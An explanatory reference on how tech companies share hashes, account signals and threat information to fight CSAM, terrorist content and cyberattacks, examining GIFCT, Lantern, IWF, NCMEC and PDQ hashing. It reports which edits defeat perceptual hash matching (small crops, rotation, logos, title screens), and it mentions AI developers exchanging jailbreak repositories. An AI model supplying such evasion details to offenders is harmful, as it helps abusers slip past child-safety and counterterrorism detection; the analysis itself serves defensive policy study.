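# Which Cross-Company Safety Collaborations Share Usable Information

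## How to tell whether shared information is usable

Competing technology companies run joint bodies to warn one another about misuse of their services. They do this because people who trade abuse images, spread footage of killings or break into networks often use several companies' services at once, and each company sees only what happens on its own. Some of these bodies share codes that a computer can check against stored files. Others mostly hold meetings and publish guidance, and a few are little more than a signed statement.

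Hash databases hold short strings, called hashes, that are computed from files. A hash lets a firm recognise a copy of a known image or video without anyone sending the file. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) keeps a hash database for violent extremist material, and its *Our Impact in 2025* (2026) lists Anthropic, TikTok and Roblox among its newest members. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US non-profit, keeps one for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Signal exchanges carry account names, links and keywords as well as hashes. The main example is Lantern, which the Tech Coalition, an industry association for child safety, launched in 2023. BSR, a consultancy that assessed the programme's human rights risks, explained that Lantern was meant to supplement the hash databases and keyword lists.

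Firms in the same sector exchange warnings about cyberattacks through an Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC), and the US government runs its own automated exchange. Six developers of advanced AI models (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) share safety information under an agreement. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) dates that agreement to March 2025. Election accords are looser still, consisting of joint public promises to counter deceptive content around a vote.

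As a working definition, shared information is usable if it lets the receiving firm take a protective step it would not otherwise have taken. The information must be specific and timely enough to act on, and the firm must be permitted to use it. Even an accurate and welcome warning fails this test if the recipient had already closed the account in question or if its lawyers would not let anyone act.

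### One link, from Meta to MEGA

The Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025* follows one case from start to finish. Meta found that a 13-year-old in Brazil appeared to have distributed CSAM and might have abused an infant sibling, and it reported the case to NCMEC. Meta also had leads that pointed beyond its own services, including a link to MEGA, a cloud-storage company. Each of these leads is a signal, which is an account name, link, hash or keyword that one company passes to another because it may help find abuse there.

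Someone at the sending firm must review each signal by hand before sharing it. The law, the firm's published terms and Lantern's legal agreement must all allow the transfer. The signal must concern a breach of the firm's rules against child sexual exploitation, and sharing it must be necessary and proportionate. The sender attaches at least one tag from a common vocabulary and uploads the signal to ThreatExchange, a platform that Meta developed and lets Lantern use.

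The recipient then looks for a match, meaning something on its own service that corresponds to the shared item. This was easy for MEGA because the link pointed to its own servers. A username from Facebook may correspond to nothing on MEGA, or to a stranger with the same name. A match does not lead to a penalty by itself. Lantern has no automated enforcement, so each recipient must investigate and may act only against a breach of its own policies. MEGA's staff reviewed the link and confirmed that it led to CSAM. They then took enforcement actions, disabling the link and closing four associated accounts. MEGA's further analysis found more related accounts and signals, which it uploaded for the other members.

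An item can stall at any of these points. Of the 31 companies in Lantern at the end of 2025, only 15 had shared signals during the year. Four had not finished setting up access to ThreatExchange, 22 used it through its user interface, and five had connected their own systems to it. BSR pointed out that companies with access still need dedicated resources to act on what they receive. Reporting the outcome is voluntary, and 26 companies did so for 2025.

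Usability also depends on delay, the time between one firm detecting abuse and another being able to act on it. The Tech Coalition's account of the Brazilian case gives no dates for the upload or MEGA's response, so outsiders cannot work out the delay. Because the Tech Coalition picked the case for its own report, it is good evidence that the route can work but does not show how often it does.

### Sharing, reporting and response

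Meta's upload, its notice to NCMEC and MEGA's action on the link were three different kinds of activity, which people often confuse. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes them as follows.

- Information sharing is continuous and mutual, and usually voluntary. Firms pass on findings in anticipation of trouble.
- Incident reporting starts with an event that meets set criteria. The firm sends a formal notice to an authority, normally because a law or an agreement obliges it to, and the notice travels one way.
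- Incident response is the work of containing the harm and recovering from it, under time pressure, and the affected firm's own teams do most of it.

Meta was sharing information when it uploaded the link. Its notice to NCMEC was reporting, or close to it, because US law requires online services to send NCMEC such notices, although NCMEC is not a government body. MEGA's action was a response.

The distinction affects how much credit a sharing body deserves. The Tech Coalition described the case under the heading "Signals help safeguard infant", but by its own account it was the report to the authorities that allowed Brazilian police to step in and protect the child. Lantern's demonstrable contributions were the disabled link, the four closed accounts and a ban at Discord.

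Names are a poor guide here. GIFCT has an Incident Response Framework, but much of the activity under it is sharing in the Forum's sense, triggered by an event. GIFCT alerts its members to an attack and, if the attacker's own footage is circulating, lets them exchange hashes of it.

The Forum gives practical reasons for keeping the three separate. If joining a sharing forum exposes a firm to reporting duties, the firm will limit what it shares. Near-misses that fall below a reporting threshold may still matter for safety, so they need a voluntary channel. A duty to report also does not give anyone the capacity to respond. The Forum is an industry body whose members would bear the reporting duties, so it has a stake in the first point, but the incentive it describes is real enough.

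### What firms exchange, from most to least specific

| What moves | Examples | What a recipient can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Items a machine can match | File hashes, links, internet addresses | Search its own files or logs automatically |
| Leads about actors | Account names, payment handles, profiles of hacking groups | Have an investigator look for the same people |
| Descriptions of methods | The order in which attackers work, ways around a model's safeguards | Test its own systems and adjust its defences |
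| General good practice | Guidebooks, training modules | Revise its procedures |
| Public pledges | Election accords | Nothing directly; outsiders can hold the signatories to them |

The upper part of this ranking follows a common division in cybersecurity. *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Johnson, Badger and colleagues, 2016), a handbook from the US standards agency NIST, separates indicators from tactics, techniques and procedures. An indicator is a technical trace of an attack, such as an internet address, a domain or the hash of a malicious file. Tactics, techniques and procedures describe how an attacker behaves.

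Some material is hard to place in the table. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* lists "jailbreak repositories" among the information its members have exchanged. A jailbreak is an input that bypasses an AI model's safeguards. Each jailbreak illustrates a method, but it belongs near the top of the table because a recipient can also run the exact text against its own model. The same update mentions "enhanced safety protocols", which belong with good practice.

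Specific information is not necessarily valuable. A lone indicator may be ambiguous until someone combines it with other information, as Johnson and colleagues noted. Sharing knowledge of attackers' methods can hinder them more than sharing an indicator, because it forces them to develop new methods. Similarly, account information made up less than one percent of the signals that companies shared through Lantern in 2025, yet most of the programme's published successes relied on it. The Tech Coalition now wants members to send several signals about the same offender, because that makes a match more likely.

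### The five questions

Five questions test whether information meets the definition of usable. They apply to a particular flow of information rather than a whole organisation, because the same organisation can pass for one activity and fail for another.

One test is whether companies receive a specific item they can search for on their servers. At 5:38 a.m. on 23 June 2026, after an attack in Montreal, GIFCT alerted all its members and enabled them to share hashes of the footage that the perpetrator had produced, according to GIFCT's *Perpetrator Content Incident Activated in Response to Violent Extremist Event in Montreal* (2026). The hashes pass this test because members can use them to find copies of the footage. GIFCT's 2025 working groups brought together 178 participants from 40 countries and produced publications, which may well be worth reading but fail the test because they aren't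 items a company can search for on its servers.

*Can the recipient match it?* For years, firms could not match many known abuse videos, even when they held valid hashes of them, because firms used different types of video hash and a database could not translate one type into another. The Tech Coalition's *Building bridges between hash systems to combat CSAM* describes how NCMEC and Thorn, a child-safety non-profit, rehashed more than 220,000 known videos in formats that worked with Google's and Meta's systems. Even with a common format, results can differ between firms. Many systems use perceptual hashes, which stay nearly the same when someone resizes or lightly edits a file, and each company sets its own threshold for how similar two hashes must be to count as a match, as the Tech Coalition's *An Update on Voluntary Detection of CSAM* explains.

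*Does it arrive in time?* The MEGA link still worked when MEGA's staff reviewed it, so it could still be disabled. Other Lantern signals come too late. The Tech Coalition is asking members to favour recent events, because older signals tend to point to activity that the recipient has already found and dealt with. The public record often doesn't show whether information arrived in time. For example, *From Reaction to Retaliation* (Sangwan, 2026) dates the shooting at a San Diego mosque to 18 May 2026, and GIFCT (2026) activated its procedure for perpetrators' footage at 11:18 a.m. on 19 May. Whether that was fast depends on when the footage began to spread, which can't be determined from these dates.

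Shared information is usable only if the recipient is allowed to act on it. Classified warnings often fail this test. Clearances are slow and expensive to get, and many firms employ people who cannot hold one because they are not US citizens, as Johnson and colleagues observed. Declassifying a warning only partly solves the problem. In the US government's exchange, an indicator can be unclassified while the background that explains it stays secret, according to the Department of Homeland Security Office of Inspector General's audit *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing* (2022). The agreement among the AI developers is better in this respect, at least on paper, because it lists the permitted uses. A firm that learns of a jailbreak from a rival therefore knows that it may build defences against it.

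*Does the recipient report back?* MEGA returned new signals to the other Lantern members, who could then continue their own investigations. A sender that hears nothing back cannot tell useful warnings from useless ones and will keep sending both. One federal agency described roughly this problem with the government exchange, telling the DHS Office of Inspector General that the operator did not promptly confirm whether the indicators agencies reported were adequate or what their impact might be.

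### Why member counts and totals do not answer them

Most of these bodies publish how many members they have and how many items they handled. Two audits of the government exchange, Automated Indicator Sharing, show how little either number can indicate about whether the shared information is usable.

From 2019 to 2020, the exchange grew from 45 to 52 federal participants and from 223 to 252 others. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which runs it, reported that the number of indicators grew 162 percent, to about 12 million a year, but the DHS Office of Inspector General could not validate that figure. Participants interviewed by the inspectors said most indicators lacked the context needed to act on them. Some indicators flagged things that later proved harmless, which could cause needless security work for recipients. The inspectors interviewed only eight participants,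 so "most" reflects the impressions of a few users, but the previous audit had found the same weakness.

The later audit, the DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), reports that indicators rose from about 1 million in 2023 to more than 10 million in 2024, while the number of participants stood at 105, down from 304 in 2020. A single private company, which had joined in March 2024, supplied 89 percent of the public collection and 83 percent of the federal one. Either the indicator count or the participant count alone would therefore give a misleading picture of the program. The inspectors gathered little evidence on whether recipients could use the material. They asked 135 participants for their views and heard from ten, all private, though those they interviewed found the exchange useful.

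GIFCT (2026) counted about 123,500 new hashes and 14 activations of its incident framework in 2025. Those numbers measure what senders did, so a hash that nobody matches counts as much as one that leads to a thousand removals. RH-ISAC (2026), the centre for retail and hospitality firms, reported that it had 333 core members and that 59 percent of members actively share. The percentage is more informative than the member count, but it also measures what senders did.

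Lantern comes closest to counting results. Its members shared 983,602 signals in 2025 and reported action against 31,504 accounts, 27,646 links and 17,778 pieces of content. These action figures are better read as a minimum than divided by the number of signals to get a success rate, which would be about eight percent. One set of signals from Meta led the payments company Block to 18 accounts, an action in 2025 may stem from a signal shared in an earlier year, and some recipients reported nothing. The Tech Coalition counts only actions beyond those the sender had already taken, which is close to the definition of usable information, though only the recipient can know whether it would have found the account anyway.

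## Sharing fingerprints of known images and videos

Hashes are the most specific items that technology companies exchange. A recipient needs only software that computes the same type of hash from its own files and looks for close matches, so it can check millions of uploads without an investigator. However, hash matching detects only copies of material that somebody has already found.

### How a perceptual hash works

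A cryptographic hash such as MD5 changes completely when any part of a file changes. This makes it useful for finding exact copies, but people who share abuse images and attack videos often alter the files, and the services they use often compress uploads or convert them to other formats. Perceptual hashes tolerate such changes because they are based on how the picture looks.

PDQ, which Facebook released as open-source code in August 2019, turns an image into 256 ones and zeros. The documentation for imghash, a software library, lists the early steps of this conversion, and *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (Dalins, Wilson and Boudry, 2019) explains the rest.

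1. The software reduces the image to a grid of 64 by 64 grey values and smooths it. Colour, file format and original size drop out at this point.
2. A discrete cosine transform describes the grid as a mixture of wave patterns, some broad and some fine. PDQ keeps 256 of the resulting numbers, which capture the overall layout of light and dark.
3. PDQ finds the median of these numbers. It writes a 1 for each number above the median and a 0 for each of the others.
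4. A separate quality score shows whether the picture had enough detail to be worth hashing. A photograph of a blank wall would score low. PDQ's own documentation, as pkg.go.dev (a catalogue of software packages) quotes it, recommends discarding any hash that scores 49 or less.

A computer compares two images by counting the positions at which their hashes differ. This count is the Hamming distance. Two hashes with a distance of 20 agree at the other 236 positions, and PDQ's developers would treat the images as a match. Their documentation sets the maximum distance for a match at 31, while Dalins and colleagues give it as 30. These limits are the same in practice because a hash split at the median has as many ones as zeros, so the distance between two such hashes is always even.

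Two unrelated images should have a distance near 128, because each of the 256 bits is as likely to agree as to disagree. If the bits were also independent, the distance would have a standard deviation of √(256 × ½ × ½) = 8, so 31 would be twelve standard deviations below the average. Two unrelated images would then come that close about once in 10³⁷ comparisons. Raising the limit to 60 would make a chance match more than 10¹⁹ times as likely, though still rarer than one in 10¹⁷.

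Fingerprints of real photographs are less random than coin tosses. Dalins and colleagues found that some bits were 1 more often than others, particularly among abuse images. They had expected some of this because certain compositions recur within a genre (passport photographs all show a head and shoulders against a flat background). False matches are therefore likely to come from pictures that share a layout, and a looser matching limit allows more of them. If only one upload in a million matched wrongly, a service that received a billion uploads a day would still send its reviewers a thousand innocent images daily.

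Dalins and colleagues, who worked for the Australian Federal Police and Monash University, tested PDQ on 225,887 images from ten child-abuse investigations. They altered each image in several ways and checked whether the new hash stayed within 30 of the old one.

| Change to the image | Result |
|---|---|
| New file format | 99.96 percent still matched |
| Text in a corner | The vast majority matched, most at a distance below 10 |
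| Reduction to a thumbnail | Almost all matched at 256 pixels, but many failed at 64 |
| Large opaque logo in a corner | Just over half failed |
| Cropping | Removing less than 5 percent of the picture was enough to break the match |
| Rotation | Matches fell away sharply beyond about 5 degrees |

A firm can store extra hashes that anticipate rotation and similar changes. Even with these, the closest hash to a cropped image was about 57 away on average, so the firm would also have to raise its limit to nearly 60, which means slower searches and more false matches. PDQ works well on files altered by ordinary sharing but poorly against people trying to evade it, as its developers acknowledge. Facebook's companion method for video similarly recognised videos after changes of format, size and compression, but a five-second title screen at the start caused many matches to fail.

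### What the GIFCT database holds

GIFCT's database held about 2.4 million hashes at the end of 2025, according to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026). They represent about 408,000 distinct items: 329,000 images, 79,000 videos and 200 texts from PDF files. There are nearly six hashes per item, probably in part because GIFCT combines several types of hash. GIFCT's *Advances in Hashing for Counterterrorism* defends this practice as a balance between accuracy and the amount of computation required. Altered copies of the same video would add more hashes.

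A year earlier, GIFCT had counted about 2.3 million hashes and the same 408,000 items, so the range of material the database covers barely changed despite the year's additions. Members may have been adding new variants of old footage, or removed about as many items as they added. A reader who saw only the hash total would conclude that the database had grown by about five percent.

Many members do not use the database. GIFCT had 39 members at the end of 2025 but names only 23 platforms and companies that have connected to it or are doing so. The 23 include Discord, Dropbox, MEGA, Microsoft, Pinterest, Twitch and Zoom, and some entries overlap because Facebook, Instagram and Meta are listed separately. The list is the same as the previous year's except for the removal of X, a very large platform and founding member that left GIFCT in 2025 to concentrate on its internal safety work. Seven companies,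 including TikTok, Snap and Roblox, joined GIFCT that year, a record for recruitment, but none of them is on the list. Connecting takes time, so some may be added later.

A member that adds a hash to the database also labels it. When another member finds an upload that matches the hash closely enough, it has someone review the upload and decides under its own rules whether to remove it. As in Lantern, a match does not automatically lead to removal. Members do not exchange user data.

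GIFCT explains on its page about the database that reviewers can use the labels to see what type of content to expect and which terrorist organisation, if any, is behind it. About 92 percent of hashes have a behaviour label. Of these, 76 percent concern glorification of terrorist acts, 16 percent graphic violence, 6 percent recruitment and instruction, and 2 percent imminent credible threats. Glorification, the most common label, also depends most on context. A clip that glorifies an attack when a supporter posts it may be evidence when a journalist or a war-crimes archive posts it, but the hash is the same.

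Members can record whether they agree with a label, and other members can see this feedback. At the end of 2025, only about 2 percent of hashes had any feedback, nearly all of it in agreement. For the rest, recipients can rely only on the contributor's judgement.

GIFCT knew about this weakness. In 2024 it convened a working group on the database, led by researchers from START, a US terrorism research consortium. They took evidence from member companies and from experts at six government and civil-society organisations. The group found barriers that kept members from giving feedback. The resulting report, GIFCT's *Hash-Sharing Database Review*, made recommendations on transparency and accuracy, which GIFCT agreed to implement during 2025. The share of hashes with feedback was 2 percent both before and after that year of work.

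### How quickly hashes follow an attack

GIFCT's Incident Response Framework is meant to get hashes into the database while footage of an attack is still spreading. Since September 2025 it has had three types of activation. A Perpetrator Content Incident covers footage or other material the attacker produced. A Digital Footprint Incident covers attackers who had a significant online presence but produced no media as part of the attack. An Incident Advisory covers events that are still unclear. Only a Perpetrator Content Incident opens the database to hashes of the attacker's material, and GIFCT's Operating Board, made up of member companies, must formally approve each one. Two older procedures, the Content Incident and the Content Incident Protocol, used to open the database in the same way.

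GIFCT created the protocol in response to the killings at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019, so that attack has no activation time to measure. GIFCT's *Content Incident Protocol* dates the first activation to 1:09 p.m. US Eastern time on 9 October 2019, after an attack on a synagogue in Halle, Germany. By then it was evening in Halle, hours after the midday attack.

More is known about the attack in Buffalo, New York, where a gunman livestreamed a shooting at a supermarket on 14 May 2022. The shooting began at 2:30 p.m., according to ADL, a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism and extremism. Twitch cut off the stream within two minutes of the first violence, said Hany Farid, an adviser to the Counter Extremism Project. GIFCT sent its alert at 4:52 p.m. (GIFCT, 2022), and the footage did not qualify for the database until then. Other companies therefore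 could not get hashes of the video through GIFCT until about two hours and 20 minutes after Twitch acted. The companies were already in touch during that time, so some may have acted on a warning alone.

By 6:31 p.m. the next day, members had added hashes of about 740 distinct images and 130 distinct videos. These totals do not show when the first hash arrived or when another company first matched it, the times that matter most for judging the delay. ADL reported that the footage had been online for days and noted that Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and YouTube were all GIFCT members. People also kept making new versions. By the end of 2025, the database held 46,280 hashes labeled Buffalo.

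The alert took much longer after the shooting at the San Diego mosque in May 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Teen Suspects Dead After 3 Killed at San Diego Mosque* (2026) reports that police responded at around 11:40 a.m. Pacific time on 18 May. GIFCT's alert followed more than 20 hours later. There had been a livestream, and prosecutors in North Carolina have charged a 17-year-old who they allege recorded it and spread the attackers' writings, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. GIFCT activates the procedure when an attacker's footage is circulating online, so the delay may include hours when few copies were online, but a recording could have begun to spread on the first day. Members added about 110 distinct items before GIFCT closed the activation two days later.

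Other attacks in 2026 produced fewer still. GIFCT's *Incident Response* (2026) counted about 45 distinct items after an attack in Trescore Balneario, Italy, about six after one in Montreal, and about four after one in Schongau, Germany. Low numbers are hard to interpret because matching may have stopped the footage early, few people may have tried to post it, or few members may have contributed hashes.

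GIFCT activated its framework seven times in 2024 and 14 times in 2025, but the number of activations that allowed hash sharing fell from four to two. The two in 2025 followed stabbings in Pirkkala, Finland, and Odintsovo, near Moscow. GIFCT sent the alert about Odintsovo on 16 December, and by the end of the month the database held 6,652 hashes for that attack. It held 99 for the Pirkkala attack after seven months.

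Part of the overall rise comes from new categories, since six of the 14 activations were Incident Advisories, a type that did not exist in 2024. The starting figure is also uncertain. The report for 2024 lists seven activations that year, while the table in the following report shows five, omitting those for Mumbai and Aleppo. The increase does show that GIFCT alerted its members to attacks more often, and it gave them briefings and updates when it did. Activations that allow hash sharing have since become more frequent. GIFCT announced four between late September and late October 2026, after attacks in Italy, South Africa, Romania and Malaysia, which brings the year's total to at least eight.

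### Lists of child abuse and intimate images

The CSAM databases have a firmer legal basis, because images of child sexual abuse are illegal almost everywhere, regardless of their captions. They also rely more on people employed to check entries.

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds CSAM and has it taken down, held 3,224,085 hashes at the end of 2025, according to IWF's *All-time hash data*. Each hash stands for one image or video, so the total should be compared with GIFCT's 408,000 items. An assessor looks at every file and grades its severity before it goes on the list, and a separate team reviews the assessments. The grades correspond to the law in the UK, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, so a recipient in any of those countries can tell whether it may act. They also correspond to a baseline from Interpol, the international police organisation.

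In 2025, 54 IWF members subscribed to the list. The charity also exchanges data with the British police's image database, which can confirm that a person who looks like an adult is a known victim aged 16 or 17. Smaller companies can now check uploads with the Image Intercept tool. IWF's *Trustees’ Annual Report & Accounts* (2025) says that the charity prioritised the tool to help companies comply with the UK's Online Safety Act, whose codes of practice require services to use hash matching against CSAM.

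NCMEC runs more than one list. Its analysts review reported files and list the hashes of those they confirm as abuse. Companies also use an NCMEC platform to exchange hashes of material they found and classified themselves. How much an entry has been checked therefore depends on which list it came from, and a careful recipient might act at once on a match with an analyst-confirmed hash but review a match with a company-classified one.

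StopNCII deals with intimate images of adults that someone has shared, or threatens to share, without consent. SWGfL, a British online-safety charity, launched it in 2021 with Meta's support. The person in the picture selects it on their own phone or computer. Only its hash leaves the device, and participating companies receive that hash. Because nobody at StopNCII sees the image, the victim avoids a humiliating review by strangers, but no one can check an entry until a company finds a matching upload. NCMEC offers a similar service, Take It Down, for people who were under 18 in the picture.

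| Database | Who checks an entry before it circulates | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| GIFCT | The member that adds it; other members may comment | Members that sign an agreement and connect |
| IWF | IWF assessors and a quality team | Subscribing members, police, users of Image Intercept |
| NCMEC | NCMEC analysts, or the contributing company, depending on the list | Participating companies |
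| StopNCII | Nobody | Participating companies |

Human review takes time. IWF assessed 514,831 files in 2025 and added 317,101 new ones to its list, or roughly 870 a day. Hotlines in the international network INHOPE exchanged more than 4.7 million records of suspected CSAM, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. The two figures count different things, but they suggest how much material waits for a human decision. A StopNCII hash is ready within minutes because nobody reviews it. In every case there is a further delay until the receiving company refreshes its copy of the list, and the published totals don't include how often companies do that.

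### Where hash matching fails

Hash matching cannot find a new image. Generative AI has made this a bigger problem, since an offender can now produce new abuse images instead of trading old ones. INHOPE lists AI-generated content among the rising trends. Once someone has reported a generated image, hash matching can still find further copies of it, but there may be few copies if every image is different.

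End-to-end encryption also prevents a company from checking images and videos on its servers, which hold only scrambled data. Three GIFCT members offered end-to-end encrypted messaging at the end of 2025. Software could hash a picture on the user's phone before they send it, but many privacy experts regard that as a form of surveillance. In 2021, Apple announced a plan to check photos on users' devices for matches, but dropped it the next year after strong objections.

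People can also store a file on one service and advertise the link on another. A report that GIFCT produced with the UK Home Office found that terrorist material remained available on file-sharing services despite hash matching and other moderation. Links posted elsewhere were exceptionally difficult to monitor. A hash of the file does not help a company that sees only the link.

Sharing can also fail because hash formats are incompatible. Microsoft gives away PhotoDNA, the best-known perceptual hash for abuse images, but when Dalins and colleagues wrote in 2019, its licence largely restricted use to organisations dealing with child abuse, so terrorism databases needed a different format. Converting entries to another format requires the original files, as it did for the videos that NCMEC and Thorn rehashed. GIFCT stores no originals, and its members delete theirs when their retention periods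 end. After that, nobody can convert an entry unless another copy turns up.

### Who checks the list

The lack of originals matters even more when an entry is wrong. If one company mistakes a news report for propaganda and shares the hash, every connected company may find the same report and have to decide what to do about it. Outsiders cannot inspect the entry. Other members can see its labels, but not the content unless a copy appears on their own service.

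Civil-society critics have long objected to such lists on these grounds, and have also questioned whose content they include. GIFCT's database originally covered only groups on a United Nations sanctions list for al-Qaeda and the Islamic State. BSR's *Human Rights Assessment* (2021), which GIFCT commissioned, examined this and other risks. According to GIFCT's summary, many of the people consulted thought the database reflected a wider bias in counterterrorism, with too much attention to Islamist material and too little to white supremacist content.

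GIFCT responded by widening the criteria for its database. A July 2021 report (GIFCT, 2021) set out options for expansion, and the database now also accepts attackers' manifestos and branded propaganda from groups that no government has listed. GIFCT publishes yearly statistics on the labels and stresses that a match does not automatically lead to removal. It also lets members challenge or withdraw entries and requires members to follow a code of conduct.

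The wider criteria are a fair answer to the charge of bias, at least on paper, but not to the charge that nobody independent checks the entries. More types of content also give members more opportunities to make mistakes. The point about automatic removal is weaker than it sounds, because GIFCT does not dictate how members use the hashes. The database removes nothing, but a member could set its own systems to delete every match without anyone reviewing it. Statistics on labels do not show whether the labels are right. To find out, an outside reviewer would have to check a sample of entries and be able to see the material. GIFCT announced a new Independent Advisory Council in November 2026, but under the rules in its latest annual report, only GIFCT and member companies that have signed its agreement may use the database.

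Another concern is government influence over shared databases. The Global Network Initiative's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* gives the example of Ireland's central bank. The bank is a "trusted flagger" under EU law, so platforms must prioritize its reports of illegal content, such as scams. If a body like that also contributed to a shared database, companies would find its entries harder to question than a rival's. GIFCT limits this risk by keeping governments out of the database, though it notifies the affected government when it activates the procedure for an attacker's footage.

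### What membership offers Anthropic

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, is an odd fit for a hash database because its users upload pictures and documents to a chatbot and do not broadcast them to other users. The company therefore has little of the circulating footage that GIFCT's members try to stop. GIFCT does not list it among its connected platforms, which focus primarily on user-generated content.

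A chatbot developer could still check uploads against the hashes. A match would show that a user has a known piece of propaganda, which might be a reason to look at what the user wants the model to do with it. But a researcher or content moderator might upload the same file, so the request would be more informative than the match. People mostly exchange text with chatbots, and the database contains only about 200 texts. The model's responses are new, so no hashes of them exist.

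The incident alerts look more promising. After an activation, members receive bulletins that may include information for their investigators. If a bulletin identified an attacker's accounts on other services, Anthropic could look for the same person among its users, check whether they had used Claude to prepare the attack, and warn other members about the method. A social network would not have this information.

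GIFCT has started to make such exchanges easier. *GIFCT's 2025 Working Groups Deliver Multistakeholder Outputs Progressing Safety Efforts Online* (Charley G., 2026) describes a revised non-disclosure agreement that lets members' investigators share more information, and a working group that mapped how extremists use AI to recruit, radicalise and mobilise people. Another group, for 2026, covers audio, link sharing and how users move between services.

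## Passing on leads about accounts and links

Lantern, the Tech Coalition's child-safety exchange, lets companies share details such as usernames, email addresses and payment handles. This can help because some online child abuse leaves no file for a company to hash. For example, an adult may befriend a child in a game, move the conversation to a messaging app and never send a known image on either service. The two companies may still be able to recognise the offender, because people often reuse these details.

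### Joining Lantern

Lantern is free for participants and open only to companies, which excludes police forces, governments, charities and researchers. The Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2023* lists seven conditions for admission. An applicant must have staff who can review signals by hand, published rules against child sexual exploitation, and a public privacy policy that tells users when the company may share their information for safety reasons. It must be able to report offences to NCMEC or a similar body and to hear users' appeals. It must also have internal procedures for handling signals and commit to complying with privacy law.

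Successful applicants sign one agreement with all the other participants. BSR's *Tech Coalition Human Rights Impact Assessment of the Lantern Program* (2023) describes the version in force at the launch, which put the Tech Coalition in charge of compliance. The Tech Coalition could expel a participant, move the database to another host or end the agreement.

These conditions keep some companies out. One of the 26 participants in 2024 had to leave because it could not meet the annual compliance requirements, according to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024*. Joining is also slow, although Meta and the Tech Coalition shortened onboarding by nearly five weeks that year.

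### From upload to review

Every signal must carry a tag naming the type of abuse, such as grooming, distribution of CSAM or sextortion (blackmail with sexual images). The uploader must also indicate how severe the violation is and whether its staff have reviewed it. Optional tags include the number of the uploader's report to NCMEC and the name of another platform where the offender seems to be active. Companies tagged 24 platforms in 2025, up from ten the year before. These platform tags help with matching, since an investigator at Roblox can start with the signals that mention Roblox.

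Meta hosts the database on ThreatExchange for free, while the Tech Coalition decides who gets access. BSR warned that this arrangement could make the Tech Coalition less independent, and that the database might one day need more resources than Meta could provide. Since 2024, companies have been able to send a signal to selected participants instead of all of them.

Lantern's ban on automatic enforcement relies on participants' promise to review signals by hand, which is hard to enforce. BSR reported that most participants checked signals manually but that others might act on them without verification, partly because they had few moderators. The Tech Coalition later asked applicants for more detailed confirmation that they had enough staff. It also requires yearly training and a compliance survey, though the survey relies on self-reporting.

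### Why the smallest class may be the most useful

| Type of signal | Shared in 2024 | Shared in 2025 | Share of 2025 total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links | 141,923 | 574,702 | 58 percent |
| Hashes | 101,285 | 369,230 | 38 percent |
| Keywords and AI prompts | 367 | 32,729 | 3 percent |
| Account information | 52,761 | 6,941 | 0.7 percent |
| Total | 296,336 | 983,602 | |

The total more than tripled in a year, while account information fell by 87 percent. The Tech Coalition wants to reverse that decline but has not said what caused it. In 2024 it had encouraged companies to favour small, high-quality uploads over bulk data. This may have discouraged companies from sharing long lists of accounts, although they still shared long lists of links.

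Account information matters most for the kinds of abuse that hash databases miss. It made up 96 percent of the signals tagged as grooming in 2025 and 97 percent of those tagged as sextortion. An account can also lead investigators to other accounts and victims. In one case, signals from Twitch led Meta to the Facebook account of a man who appeared to be exploiting several boys. He seemed to be the head coach at a children's football academy in Britain, and he also posed as a teenage girl on Instagram. Police later arrested him.

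The best figure on the value of account information comes from a small trial in 2024. One company, which the Tech Coalition calls Platform A, noticed that offenders kept opening new accounts, posting CSAM and telling viewers to contact them under particular usernames for more. It passed the usernames to Platform B, which investigated and took action against 73.5 percent of them. That rate is very high, but the conditions were unusually good because Platform A had confirmed the abuse and sent the usernames to a single company where they were likely to match. When a company shares a username with 30 others, most of them will have no use for it. The Tech Coalition also did not publish the number of usernames, which could be a few dozen or several thousand.

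Links can be just as productive when the company receiving them can act on them. During Lantern's pilot phase, MEGA shared links to CSAM that it had removed from its servers. Nobody could open the files any more, but Meta could still look for people who had posted the links. Meta's *Lantern program protecting children online* (2023) reports that the company removed more than 10,000 Facebook profiles, pages and Instagram accounts in the resulting investigation. No other published Lantern case comes close to that number.

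Many links are weaker evidence than MEGA's, however. Most links companies uploaded in 2024 had only a general CSAM tag. The Tech Coalition suggested that companies may find such links in advertisements or discussions and pass them on without opening them. The recipient then has to find out what they lead to. Hashes are also limited, since about two-thirds of those shared in 2024 were video MD5 hashes, which find only exact copies.

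### Delay and stale signals

By the end of 2025, five companies had connected their own systems to Lantern through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software collect new signals and look for matches as they come in. At the 22 companies that used the manual interface, someone has to log in and look. A signal that arrives on Friday evening may go unseen until Monday, or for much longer if the company's only investigator is busy.

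The manual interface is also a poor fit for most of what Lantern contains. Companies shared an average of about 2,700 signals a day in 2025, too many for a person to check one at a time. Only about 19 of these were account information, few enough for one investigator to read. Hashes and links are better suited to software, which most participants had not connected. Those participants could export signals in bulk and match them elsewhere if the interface allows it, but BSR had recommended preventing bulk downloads to protect privacy.

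The Tech Coalition plans to help companies handle large volumes of hashes and links. It also plans to move more companies to the API, which only two used in 2024. The Tech Coalition's *Initiate 2026* describes a hackathon where Meta ran sessions on connecting existing participants and improving the manual interface.

The Tech Coalition admits that some signals are stale by the time anyone looks at them. Others no longer work because offenders have changed their methods. In one sextortion case, Meta shared Discord usernames and links connected to a 17-year-old in Brazil. Discord and Roblox found new accounts to act on, but some signals matched accounts they had already removed. The Tech Coalition says these matches validated the companies' earlier decisions. Such a match may help an investigator, but it does not meet this reference's definition of usable information if it leads to no new protective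 step.

Old signals can still be useful. A company that joined Lantern in 2024 compared the backlog of signals with recent high-risk conversations on its platform and found several users discussing the sexual abuse of their own children. It took action against those users and reported them to NCMEC.

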